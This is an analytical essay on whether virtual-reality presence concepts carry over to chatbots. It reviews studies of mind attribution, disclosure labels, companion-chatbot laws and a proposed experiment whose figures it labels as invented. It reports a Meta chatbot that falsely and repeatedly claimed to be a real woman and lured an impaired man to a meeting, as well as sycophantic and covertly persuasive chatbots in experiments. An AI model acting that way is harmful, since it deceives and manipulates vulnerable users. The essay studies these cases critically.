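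Loneliness might also make people both talk to a chatbot more and see it as caring more readily. Among respondents with few social connections, 46% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, compared with 30% of those with many. Enthusiasm for technology could have a similar effect, which would help explain why frequent users give higher ratings to nearly everything, including the quality of AI's advice.

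Of the respondents under 45, 45% thought that AI cared about them, compared with 19% of the older ones. But in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reported an experiment with 1,530 American adults in which people aged 18 to 26 appeared to anthropomorphise a simulated language model less than older people did. Young adults who use AI for company are probably not typical of young adults in general.

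Whether people see ChatGPT as conscious may depend more on the kind of AI they use than on how often they use it. Colombatto and colleagues asked separately about use of digital assistants such as Siri, general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and social AI such as Replika. Only social AI use was clearly linked to seeing ChatGPT as conscious. Each step up an eight-point frequency scale, from never to more than once a day, went with a consciousness rating about 4.5 points higher. Chatbot use was not clearly linked to the ratings, even when the chatbot was ChatGPT itself. People who get used to a companion that talks about its feelings may start to see minds in other systems too, or people who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to download companions.

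*Chatbots as social companions* (2025), by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, compared regular users of companion chatbots with non-users. Users described the relationship as good for their social health, while non-users expected it to be harmful. Colombatto and colleagues cite the study as also finding that people who saw AI as more humanlike had a better impression of it and better social health. This is some evidence that seeing a chatbot as humanlike isn't always harmful. But people whose companion made them miserable would probably have stopped using it, and so wouldn't have been counted as users.

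Random assignment can establish the direction of causation. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which reading as few as three of ChatGPT's answers led people to attribute more mental capacities to it, so exposure can raise attribution, at least for a while. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* used randomly assigned videos and found that a description can do the same without any conversation. Neither result shows how much of the gap between light and heavy users comes from use itself. Measuring that would take a trial in which participants are randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot more or less, and are asked about its mind before and after.

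### Intelligence, experience and trust

The advice experiment by Colombatto and colleagues suggests that people do not rely on AI because they think it cares, even though belief that AI cares and trust in its advice rise together in the table. Participants rated ChatGPT on twenty mental states, which fell into two groups, intelligence (including memory, planning and reasoning) and experience (including pleasure, fear and guilt). ChatGPT averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

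Participants who rated ChatGPT's intelligence ten points higher took about three percentage points more of the advice that contradicted their own answers. Those who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took slightly less, although this link was weaker (p = 0.042). Frequent users of social AI, who saw ChatGPT as more conscious, also took less of its advice.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people take intelligence as a sign of reliability and may think an emotional adviser would be biased or unpredictable. This explanation is plausible for factual questions like those in the experiment.

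People can also attribute intelligence to an AI out of practical habit, without taking a view on whether it has feelings. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* observes that people can predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. If that works well for the man at his laptop, he has some reason to call the interviewer intelligent but none to call it sad.

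But trust based on perceived intelligence may be misplaced. Participants with a more accurate adviser were no more likely to follow it (r = 0.06), probably because they rarely knew the right answers. Following the advice also did not make their own answers more accurate. For factual questions, a chatbot that sounds knowledgeable may therefore cause more over-trust than one that seems to have feelings.

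### A man who thought a chatbot was a woman

The main issue in one widely reported case was whether there was a human at all. Thongbue Wongbandue, known as Bue, was a 76-year-old man from New Jersey. According to Longreads, his mind had declined since a stroke in 2017, and Facebook had become his main social outlet. The Independent's *Cognitively impaired man traveled to NYC to meet Facebook chatbot* adds that he had recently got lost while walking near his home.

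On Facebook Messenger, Bue exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot Meta had derived from a character it created with Kendall Jenner. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman. The New Daily's *How a flirty Meta AI chatbot led to grandfather’s death* (2026) quotes one message as "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It also invited him to an apartment in New York and gave an address. MWN Lifestyle reports that he set out on 25 March 2025, fell near Rutgers University and died three days later.

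*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) first reported the story for Reuters. Horwitz also found that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to claim to be real. After Reuters asked about the guidelines, Meta changed the ones about conversations with children.

Bue mistook Billie for a real woman. A real woman would have had feelings, so this mistake is enough to explain why he believed that Billie had them. Nor was this a plausibility illusion in Slater's sense, because Bue didn't know that the events were unreal. A human fraudster might have deceived him in much the same way, and his wife feared that someone was luring him to the city to rob him.

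Many cues pointed to a real woman. The chatbot had a woman's name and image, flirted with the user, claimed to be real and gave a street address. It also messaged him on an app that people ordinarily use to talk to other people. Particle.news' *Meta Revises AI Chatbot Guidelines Following Fatal Lure of Elderly User* mentions a small "AI" label as a cue to the contrary. The case shows that such a label can fail, at least when the user is cognitively impaired and the chatbot claims to be real, but it doesn't show how often labels fail.

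Nobody knows whether Bue would have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. The flirting and the address alone might have been enough to make him go, or he might have ignored a chatbot that flirted just as much but never suggested meeting. His illness may have mattered more than any single message. Even so, the claim served no good purpose, and a rule against such claims needs no further evidence, because a company shouldn't let its chatbots falsely claim to be real.

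### Richard Dawkins and Claude

Richard Dawkins knew throughout his exchange with Claude that he was talking to software. *When Dawkins met Claude* (Dawkins, 2026), an essay published on 2 May, starts from the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

Sorbonne Université's *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness* sets out Dawkins's argument. He argues that if a machine can hold its own under long and searching questioning, that counts against denying that it is conscious. He says Claude can do this, because over three days it composed sonnets about the Forth Bridge, made jokes and analysed his unpublished novel. He then asks what more it could take, if such machines are not conscious.

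This challenge has some force. People who once said that no unconscious machine could do such things now have to explain why they changed the test, or name a better one. We also judge that other people are conscious largely from what they say and do. Mindplex's *Richard Dawkins reflects on AI consciousness* (2026) is sympathetic, and its author also finds conversations with these systems indistinguishable from conversations with intelligent humans.

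The argument is weakest where it moves from intelligence to experience. By Mindplex's own account, Turing proposed that we should accept that a machine *thinks* if it passes his test. A system could think without feeling anything, and the public seems to find this easy to imagine, since it credits ChatGPT with far more intelligence than experience. People also share bodies and an evolutionary history, so they have a reason beyond conversation to believe that other people are conscious.

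In *Dawkins*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) replied that the chatbot is "all talk". A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about feelings, so it could produce convincing talk about experience whether or not it had any. This undermines such talk as evidence, but doesn't show that Claude is unconscious. Two other responses don't answer the argument. The NESS's *Richard Dawkins Discovers AI and Philosophy* (2026) criticizes Dawkins for writing outside his field without adequately consulting an expert, and Ingram, in *Has Richard Dawkins lost his mind or has AI gained one?*, reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "the Claude Delusion".

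Dawkins's conversations also contained cues that his argument doesn't depend on. When he asked Claude what it was like to be Claude, it said it didn't know whether being Claude was like anything. This is self-reflection, the feature that most often made Claude's passages seem conscious to Korean readers. Dawkins replied, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." Olson reports that Claude's response to Dawkins's novel moved him, and that he called the response "so subtle, so sensitive, so intelligent". Dawkins supplied one cue himself by renaming Claude "Claudia".

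Dawkins was therefore attributing a mind to the software itself, knowing that no human was there. He may not have fully believed it, because he may have meant his remark to Claude partly as banter. It is also unclear whether he over-attributed, because his view can't be checked in the way that an empty apartment could have proved Bue wrong.

An outsider also cannot tell whether the argument convinced Dawkins, or whether Claudia first seemed like somebody to him and he then found reasons to agree. The philosopher Daniel Dennett expected most people to form the belief in the second way. Brown (2026), in *Dawkins convinced by the ghosts in the machine*, recalls Dennett predicting in 2004 that people would one day call computers conscious because "They're good company", and that this would settle the matter for them. In the terms of Skarbez and colleagues, the computer's company would produce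 social presence, which would then produce the belief that it is conscious. Dawkins's essay is compatible with this, but the jokes, sonnets, literary feedback and self-reflection all reached him within the same three days, and he had no second Claude that lacked one of them for comparison, so their effects cannot be separated.

A clearer label might have helped Bue, but Dawkins already knew he was talking to an AI. These two cases don't show how common either situation is, because the press reports deaths and famous people. Horwitz heard about Bue only because someone emailed him that Meta's AI had killed a relative. If Bue's wife had persuaded him to stay home, his false belief would probably never have made the news.

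## Where the transfer from headsets to text and voice fails

By Slater's definition, people under the plausibility illusion know for sure that the events are unreal. Bue did not know that Billie was a program, and Dawkins knew that Claude was one but may still have come to believe that it was conscious. People in headsets rarely have such doubts. This is one of five differences between headsets and chat that affect what a researcher can measure in a chat.

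### Illusion mixed with conviction

*A Separate Reality* treats knowing that you are not really there as part of the feeling of being there. Most chatbot users have some of the equivalent knowledge, because they know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked 1,500 British adults who they had just talked to, and 98% to 99% said an AI chatbot, even in the group that had seen no label.

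It is harder to know for sure whether the chatbot has a mind. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a tension in long-term use between knowing that the chatbot is a program and crediting it with intentions. Dohnány et al. propose that, over long conversations, a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases can reinforce each other and strengthen mistaken beliefs. If so, someone who at first only had the illusion that the chatbot has a mind could come to believe that it does.

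A single score can't distinguish the two. Suppose 100 people rate from 0 to 100 how much a companion chatbot seems to care about them. Eighty are certain that it feels nothing, and their ratings average 30. The other twenty are convinced that it cares, and theirs average 90. The overall average is

0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 90 = 42

In this invented example, a notice then persuades ten of the believers that they were wrong. Their ratings drop to 30, which lowers the average to 36. A researcher might report that the notice had weakened the illusion, although the eighty people who never believed the chatbot had feelings respond to it exactly as before.

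Researchers can fix this by asking participants a separate question about whether they believe the chatbot has a mind, and analysing separately those who are certain it doesn't. They have to ask before the conversation. If a sad voice convinces some sceptics that the chatbot has feelings, sorting people by their beliefs afterwards would leave those people out of the sceptical group. Because asking early may itself suggest a mind, a comparison group should skip the question.

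### A conversation that really happens

Messages in a chat really do pass back and forth, so a user can agree that "the interaction was really happening" without being under any illusion. A better questionnaire item would describe something that the chat only depicts.

Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, suggest one candidate. They call the illusion of emotional understanding "emotional plausibility", and the user's recognition that the AI is not sentient "emotional truth". They cite research in which middle school students described ChatGPT as "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial. As in Slater's illusion, the students felt one thing while knowing another. Bhat also tried the same ten prompts on six chatbots and noted that Claude often replied with phrases such as "That must have been hard", which is almost what the interview avatar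 said. The audit shows that such phrases are common, but Bhat didn't test their effect on users.

The plausibility item could then become "I am being understood". But that may also be partly true, because a chatbot that replies aptly has understood the message in some ordinary sense. "It knew how I felt" would be narrower. A more serious problem is that social presence questionnaires already include questions about being understood. If the plausibility scale includes one too, the two scores will correlate because they share a question.

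Asking about the roles in the depicted event might work better. *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini, 2025) discusses how people attribute social roles to chatbots whose technical capabilities don't justify them. The man could rate the statement "It felt as if a firm was deciding whether to hire me". No firm is deciding anything, so the statement describes an illusion, and he could answer it differently from "It felt as if somebody was listening".

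This repair doesn't work for a companion app, where the depicted event is a friend listening. That event can hardly seem real unless the friend seems to be somebody, so the plausibility and social presence illusions have almost the same content and probably can't be distinguished.

### The book problem

Readers of a novel can feel transported to another place, although they see only printed words. The communication researcher Frank Biocca called this the "book problem" because it seems to show that people can feel present without immersive equipment.

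Slater and colleagues reply that a reader imagines a place rather than perceiving it. Someone in a headset could read a virtual book, glance up and still see the virtual room. Someone reading about a fire in a railway station stays in the armchair, whereas people who see the fire in a virtual station might run. Slater and colleagues write that the reader's experience may be called "presence", but that they mean something else by the word.

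The reply also rules out a place illusion in a text or voice chat, however absorbing. Plausibility can still occur without a place illusion, as Slater's comparison with a video call illustrates. A chatbot is closer to the call than to the book because it answers.

Researchers should therefore drop questions about place from chatbot studies, because the answers could be misleading. Slater and colleagues recall that the virtual bar fire had the best graphics they had ever used and some of the lowest presence scores they had seen. They blame one virtual person's repetitive movements, which participants could only complain about by giving low scores for presence. A chatbot user who is tired of repetitive replies might likewise give a low score on a question about "being there".

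Bodily measures are harder to replace, because text conversations seldom startle people. Researchers can analyse what people write instead. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that people wrote an average of 198 words to a partner they thought was human and 182 to one they thought was an AI. People who wrote more also felt closer to their partner (r = 0.26). But length mostly reflects effort, and the share of words about themselves, emotions and social life was the same with both kinds of partner.

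### Plausible from the start

According to Slater and colleagues, a headset produces the place illusion almost automatically, but designers have to work for plausibility. A chatbot produces no place illusion, but it supports plausibility by default because it answers its user and refers to them.

Plausibility scores may therefore bunch at the top of the scale, as scores on related measures have. *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions* (Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz, 2026) tested how likely people were to follow dental aftercare instructions. Ratings from those who watched a real person give the instructions averaged 6.52 out of 7, so an avatar could have scored at most 0.48 points higher. Kleinert and colleagues planned to measure trust with a money game but dropped the analysis because 47% of participants sent the maximum amount.

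Scores bunched near the top of a scale can make two illusions look separate when they are not. Suppose a voice strengthens both plausibility and social presence, but plausibility ratings already average 6.8 out of 7. Only the social presence ratings have much room to rise, so the researcher would conclude that the voice affects social presence alone.

The problem isn't inevitable. Kroczek and colleagues' participants rated the realism of their conversations with Moritz low, which left plenty of room for higher scores. Questionnaire statements that are harder to agree with would help, as would starting with a worse chatbot, such as one that sometimes ignores what the user said. But an experiment that adds faults deliberately mostly shows what destroys plausibility, and the features that build it may be different.

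### Months of use, and what happens after an error

Most headset experiments last an hour or less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites interviews with 14 Replika users who talked to it daily, for minutes to hours. Some kept it open while they worked. In another study it cites, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below all their human relationships.

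A single session may end before such a bond can form. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that a relationship with an AI takes about a week of regular use to develop, and its own experiment ran for three weeks. Participants' earlier chatbot use can also affect the results. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people's perceptions of their own companion strongly predicted how they saw a generic chatbot that wasn't designed for companionship. If one group in a small experiment happens to contain more Replika users, the resulting difference between groups could be mistaken for the effect of a cue. Researchers should ask about earlier use, assign people to versions at random, and measure them repeatedly over weeks.

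Long use also offers a way to examine Slater's claim that plausibility does not return once it is lost. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by measuring the illusion before an error, just after it, and again after the user resumes the conversation. The nearest evidence is in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), which reports that people who confided in AI companions sometimes felt distressed or sad when a reply differed from what they expected. By Slater's account, someone who had permanently lost the illusion would lose interest instead. Their distress suggests that the companion still mattered to them after the disappointing reply, though people can also be upset when a useful gadget fails.

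Anyone who has used a chatbot for months has probably seen it make several mistakes and kept using it. This doesn't show that the illusion came back. People may return out of habit or because they find it useful, and those who lost the illusion for good may have stopped using the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial suggests that attachment can also outlast at least part of the illusion.

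Slater expects the place illusion to return after a glitch because its conditions still hold, and this reasoning sometimes applies to plausibility too. A scripted character that ignores a question was never able to hear it, so the participant has discovered a permanent limitation. But a chatbot that misreads one message may answer the next one well, which restores the condition for plausibility. The claim that plausibility does not return once lost may therefore be right when people discover a permanent limitation, such as a companion remembering nothing, but wrong when they see a single mistake.

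### Telling people that it is an AI

If an illusion persists despite what people know, telling them that they are talking to an AI should change their beliefs more than their responses. The "fast friends" experiments by Kleinert and colleagues test this well because the label did change what people believed. German students exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. Human students or PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the partner's answers in advance. In the second experiment, the researchers told 334 participants that their partner was either human or an AI, regardless of which had written the answers. Participants rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles.

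Final closeness scores averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label (p = 0.028). Closeness still grew by 1.03 points during the AI-labelled exchanges, compared with 1.21 during the human-labelled ones. Subtracting this growth gives starting scores of about 2.96 with the human label and 2.69 with the AI label, so more than half of the final gap existed before the main questions began. The AI label seems to have lowered people's first impressions more than it weakened their response to what they read.

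The partner's answers also never referred to anything the participant had written, so this closeness grew with very little of the responsiveness that Slater considers necessary for plausibility. Random delays helped make the exchange seem live.

The experiment compared an AI label with a human label, and half of the people who saw the human label were being lied to. Ordinary chatbots don't usually claim to be human, so an AI label will normally have less to correct.

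The dental experiment by Benadof and colleagues included avatars with and without a label. In December 2023, 650 Americans imagined they had just received an implant, and each watched one of five videos with the same script.

| Speaker | Would follow the instructions (1 to 7) | Would return to the dentist (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 6.52 | 6.48 |
| Humanlike avatar, no label | 6.53 | 6.32 |
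| Humanlike avatar, AI label | 6.36 | 6.17 |
| Animated avatar, no label | 6.27 | 5.97 |
| Animated avatar, AI label | 6.42 | 6.16 |

Benadof and colleagues conclude that the disclosure label didn't affect people's intention to follow the instructions but made them less willing to return to the dentist. They base the second conclusion on comparing the labelled avatars with the real person, which mixes the effect of the label with the effect of using an avatar at all. Willingness to return was 0.16 points lower with the label than without it for the humanlike avatar, and 0.19 points higher for the animated one. Judging by the reported standard errors, neither difference is statistically significant. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the label had any effect.

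In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a chatbot argued for a government policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label that stayed on screen. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. But support rose by only 6.3 points when the notice quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its persuasive aim. People already knew they were talking to an AI, but not what it was trying to do. Telling the man that the avatar has instructions to encourage him might protect him from bad advice better than telling him that it is software.

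Knowing how a chatbot behaves doesn't always help, however. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. A permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less, but they felt just as understood and cared for. They were also about as convinced that they had been in the right, although the results can't rule out a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations.

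### Why the response can outlast the belief

The man can read on a label that no recruiter is listening, but he will still hear the sympathetic voice and the well-timed pause. People who jump away from the virtual cube already know it is virtual, so labeling it as virtual would not help them.

A response can survive a label without being an illusion. A good argument for a policy is as good when an AI makes it, and dental instructions are worth following whoever reads them out. The feeling of being understood is closer to social presence, but most of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants probably already knew that the chatbot was an AI, so the basic banner gave them little new information. The growth in closeness among the German students is better evidence, because there the belief changed and most of the response remained.

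None of these experiments tested a reminder that reappears every few hours over weeks of use. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders may do little for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them. Their warning is reasonable, but it is not a trial result.

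### What the law requires

Several governments have nevertheless made such notices compulsory.

| Law in force | Required notice |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The user is interacting with an AI system |
| New York's AI companion law | The AI is a computer program that can't feel human emotions; at the start of each session and at least every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | The chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could think it human; for known minors, also a reminder at least every three hours |

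The European rule has applied since August 2026 and New York's since November 2025. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* compares New York's law with California's, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains California's "reasonable person" condition. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that Hawaii's law is also in force and that nine more states' laws will take effect in 2027. Of those nine states, Connecticut and Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws*.

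Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users* points out that a duty to disclose may lapse once it is obvious that the partner is an AI. Yet people who form attachments to companion apps usually already know they are talking to an AI. New York's notice also denies that the AI has human emotions. The banners in the experiments did not address the belief that software has feelings, so their null results may not apply to New York's notice. The three-hour interval between notices will matter only to heavy users. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged around five minutes a day, so they would have seen only the notice at the start.

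Newer laws restrict what the chatbot does. New York's governor signed one on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the law prohibits twelve behaviours involving minors, including flattery and simulated emotional relationships. If children respond to these cues even when they know they are talking to a program, removing the cues should work better than reminding them again.

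### How much survives in each format

The ranking below orders the four formats by how much of the framework carries over to each, from most to least. It is a judgement based on the differences above, and no experiment has compared all four.

| Format | What carries over | What is lost or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Headset agent | Both illusions, the place illusion, and measures such as backing away | Users' certainty that nobody is there, if a language model writes the lines |
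| Screen avatar | Gaze, gestures, timing, and a background that can change while the character stays the same | The place illusion and most bodily measures |
| Voice | Timing and tone, and with suitable headphones a sense of where the speaker is | Gaze, gestures and visible scenery |
| Text | Wording, memory and role-play | Nearly everything that can vary without changing the character |

The order does not indicate how strongly people respond. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke, so text, the hardest format to study with these concepts, may still produce strong attachments. How well the framework fits can also depend more on what the conversation depicts than on its format. A text-only job interview may suit the framework better than an on-screen companion with a beautiful face, because the interview can seem real or unreal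 separately from the interviewer.

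## A study design that would separate the two illusions

None of the chatbot experiments so far both varied coherence and company separately and measured both illusions, though published methods would allow it. The design below combines several of those methods. Nobody has run it, and every result given for it is invented.

### One model behind four avatars

Participants would practise for a job interview with an AI avatar on a laptop, and all of them would know it was an AI. The same language model would write the avatar's lines in every condition, but seven cues would differ between conditions.

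| Cue | Kind | Low version | High version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Coherence | Asks again about things the participant has already explained | Builds on earlier answers |
| Timing | Coherence | Random delays | Delays that suit the length and difficulty of the reply |
| Fit to role | Coherence | Some questions belong to a different job | Every question fits the advertised job |
| Talk of feelings | Company | A neutral sentence | "I felt for you when you told me that." |
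| Self-reflection | Company | A neutral sentence | "I'm not sure why that answer stayed with me." |
| Voice | Company | Text only | A voice reads the text aloud |
| Face | Company | A still logo | An animated face |

The three coherence cues would change together, and so would the four company cues, giving four versions of the avatar. Skarbez changed only one cue of each kind in the first cliff experiment and found no effect, probably because the conditions were too similar. The drawback of changing several cues together is that the experimenter can't tell which of them made the difference.

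Changing the avatar's voice or face doesn't change the model, so the same-model criterion applies to them directly. Talk of feelings is harder, because instructing a model to sound sad changes what it computes. Instead, the model could write a neutral reply in every condition, and a separate program could then insert either a prewritten sentence about feelings or a neutral one of the same length. The inserted sentence would never be in the model's context, so the model might answer oddly if a participant asked about it. The steering vectors of Kirk and colleagues would give finer control over warmth, but they also made the model more sycophantic.

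The company cues could also make the avatar's memory seem better than it is. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth made people think that a chatbot remembered them when it didn't. Participants should therefore rate how well the avatar remembered their answers, to check that the company cues had little effect on this rating. Yan and colleagues' message classifier offers another check, because it records how often an assistant attributes a mind to itself, separately from how often the user does. The assistant's self-attributions should be much more common with the company cues and about equally common at both levels of coherence. Yan and colleagues have used the classifier only on simulated users, so people would need to check a sample of its labels.

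### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Felt plausibility | Agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements such as "It felt as if a firm was deciding whether to hire me" |
| Felt social presence | Agreement, from 0 to 100, with statements such as "It felt as if somebody was listening" |
| Stated belief about inner states | "Does the software itself have feelings?", from 0 to 100, before and after, with a rating of confidence |
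| Social behaviour | How much participants disclose about a setback at work, and whether they say goodbye |
| Over-trust | How often participants follow advice that the researchers know to be wrong |

The belief question refers to "the software itself" so that people don't answer about the interviewer as a character. A comparison group would skip the first belief question, in case it gives people the idea of a mind.

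Social behaviour is the hardest of the five to interpret. Kirk and colleagues found that participants often said goodbye to the coldest chatbot as well as to the moderately warm ones. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest one, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. People apparently say goodbye for reasons other than fondness, so the experimenter should ask them why they did.

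To measure over-trust, the study has to record a decision. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice, and points out that conversation records show what users say next but mostly not what they decide. Participants could therefore read a short brochure about an invented company and then answer sixteen factual questions about it, each once before seeing the avatar's advice and once after. Half of the advice would be wrong, and its wording would be the same in all four versions.

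The avatar also needs to give correct advice, because a participant who ignored it completely would score perfectly on the wrong advice alone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions and under-reliance as rejecting correct ones, and argues that under-reliance can do as much harm. Suppose Ana and Ben each follow seven of the eight correct pieces of advice, but Ana follows six of the wrong ones and Ben follows two. They under-rely on the avatar equally, but Ana over-relies on it more.

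Even so, people may follow less advice in the low-coherence versions because they sensibly judge the avatar to be less reliable, as with the contradictory answers in the video experiment.

### A worked example

The table gives invented averages for the four versions, followed by the effects calculated from them.

| | Plausibility | Social presence | Stated belief | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
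| Low coherence, low company | 40 | 20 | 8 | 30% |
| High coherence, low company | 62 | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Low coherence, high company | 44 | 40 | 16 | 32% |
| High coherence, high company | 68 | 58 | 26 | 42% |
| **Main effect of coherence** | 23 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| **Main effect of company** | 5 | 24 | 11 | 2 |
| **Interaction** | 2 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

A main effect is the average difference that one set of cues makes across both levels of the other. Coherence raises stated belief from 8 to 12 when company is low and from 16 to 26 when it is high, so its main effect is

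((12 − 8) + (26 − 16)) / 2 = 7

The same calculation for company gives ((16 − 8) + (26 − 12)) / 2 = 11. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of coherence, 10 − 4 = 6. In this example, coherence increases belief in a mind more when the avatar also has a face and talks about its feelings.

The two middle versions best test whether the illusions differ. Skarbez used the same comparison for the place and plausibility illusions, and no measure passed it convincingly. Here, the coherent avatar with little company scores higher on plausibility (62 against 44) and lower on social presence (30 against 40). If both scales measured the avatar's overall quality, they would rank the two versions in the same order. This reasoning holds even if a point on one scale doesn't equal a point on the other.

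Detecting an interaction takes many more participants than detecting a main effect. If scores within each version have a standard deviation of 25 and there are n people per version, the standard error is 25/√n for a main effect and 50/√n for the interaction. To have an 80% chance of being detected, an effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting the coherence effect of 14 on social presence therefore takes about 25 people per version, and detecting the interaction of 8 takes about 306 per version, or a little over 1,200 in total.

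Recruiting in several countries would also be worthwhile. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that their most humanlike chatbot seemed clearly more humanlike to people in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to people in the other three countries they sampled.

### How much of the effect runs through social presence

Coherence raised stated belief by 7 points in the example. Part of this may have happened because a coherent avatar seemed more like somebody, and this impression then affected what people believed. To estimate that part, a researcher would fit

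belief = k + d·(coherence) + e·(company) + b·(social presence)

where b is how much belief rises with each extra point of social presence among people who had the same version. Suppose b is 0.3. Coherence raised social presence by 14 points, so

- 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 points run through social presence
- 7 − 4.2 = 2.8 points remain.

The remainder includes every other way coherence affects belief. For example, someone might reason that software with such a good memory must be advanced enough to have feelings, without ever sensing that somebody was there.

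Calculating the split is easy, but interpreting it causally takes strong assumptions. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that such a split is valid under a condition called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. The first is that nothing about the participants influences which version they get. Random assignment guarantees this (*Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data*, 2021).

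The other part of the condition is that how much social presence someone felt must be unrelated to what that person would have believed anyway, among people who had the same version and were alike in every characteristic measured beforehand. This is doubtful, because an imaginative person may both sense somebody behind the avatar and readily believe that software has feelings. The estimate of b would then be too high. If the true value were 0.15, only 2.1 of the 7 points would come through social presence. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) points out that even randomisation cannot guarantee this part of the condition. Participants could fill in a scale of imaginativeness before they start, but some traits will always go unmeasured.

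Plausibility is harder to handle. The condition allows researchers to adjust only for characteristics that people had before they met the avatar, and plausibility arises afterwards. Suppose coherence makes the interview seem real, and this both strengthens social presence and separately makes people more inclined to believe the avatar has a mind. The split would then be wrong even if the researchers had measured every relevant trait. Skarbez, Brooks and Whitton's model already includes the path from plausibility to social presence, so the split is valid only if plausibility affects belief in no other way, which is one of the things the study is meant to test.

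The company cues give a second estimate of b. They raised social presence by 24 points and belief by 11, or 0.46 points of belief for each point of social presence. At that rate, 6.4 of the 7 points would be due to social presence. But an avatar that talks about its feelings also tells people it has them, which could change belief directly, so 0.46 is probably too high. Researchers who get these results should report that about 2 to 6 of the 7 points are due to social presence. Imai and colleagues also recommend calculating how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to overturn the result.

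### Matching with three switches

Configuration matching would avoid rating scales and could show which cues in the bundles matter. Slater and colleagues used four factors in their 2010 experiment, some with three levels. *A Separate Reality* describes a later version with four on-off factors. Conversation is slower than looking around a virtual room, so a chatbot version should be smaller. Three on-off cues, such as memory, fit to role and voice, would give eight configurations.

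Participants would first talk to the avatar with every cue on. Half would be told to "match how real the exchange felt", and half to "match how much someone seemed to be there". They would then start again with every cue off, talk for two minutes, and either declare a match or switch on one more cue and continue. Each two-minute exchange has to include a moment when each cue would be noticeable if it were on. For example, participants can't tell whether the avatar remembers an answer until it has a reason to mention it.

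Researchers should label the switches A, B and C and let participants learn what each one does by trying it. If a switch were labelled "voice", participants could turn it on because they reasoned that a person should have a voice, not because of anything they felt.

The acceptance probability of a configuration is the number of times participants accepted it as a match divided by the number of times they reached it. In Skarbez's bar, participants reached one configuration 54 times and accepted it 27 times, so its acceptance probability was 50%. The next table gives invented results for 60 people per instruction, with one trial each.

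| Cues switched on | "How real": accepted / reached | Probability | "Someone there": accepted / reached | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 60 | 0% | 0 / 60 | 0% |
| Memory | 3 / 30 | 10% | 1 / 20 | 5% |
| Role | 2 / 24 | 8% | 0 / 4 | 0% |
| Voice | 0 / 6 | 0% | 5 / 36 | 14% |
| Memory and role | 33 / 44 | 75% | 1 / 4 | 25% |
| Memory and voice | 2 / 8 | 25% | 30 / 44 | 68% |
| Role and voice | 1 / 3 | 33% | 2 / 6 | 33% |
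| All three | 19 / 19 | 100% | 21 / 21 | 100% |

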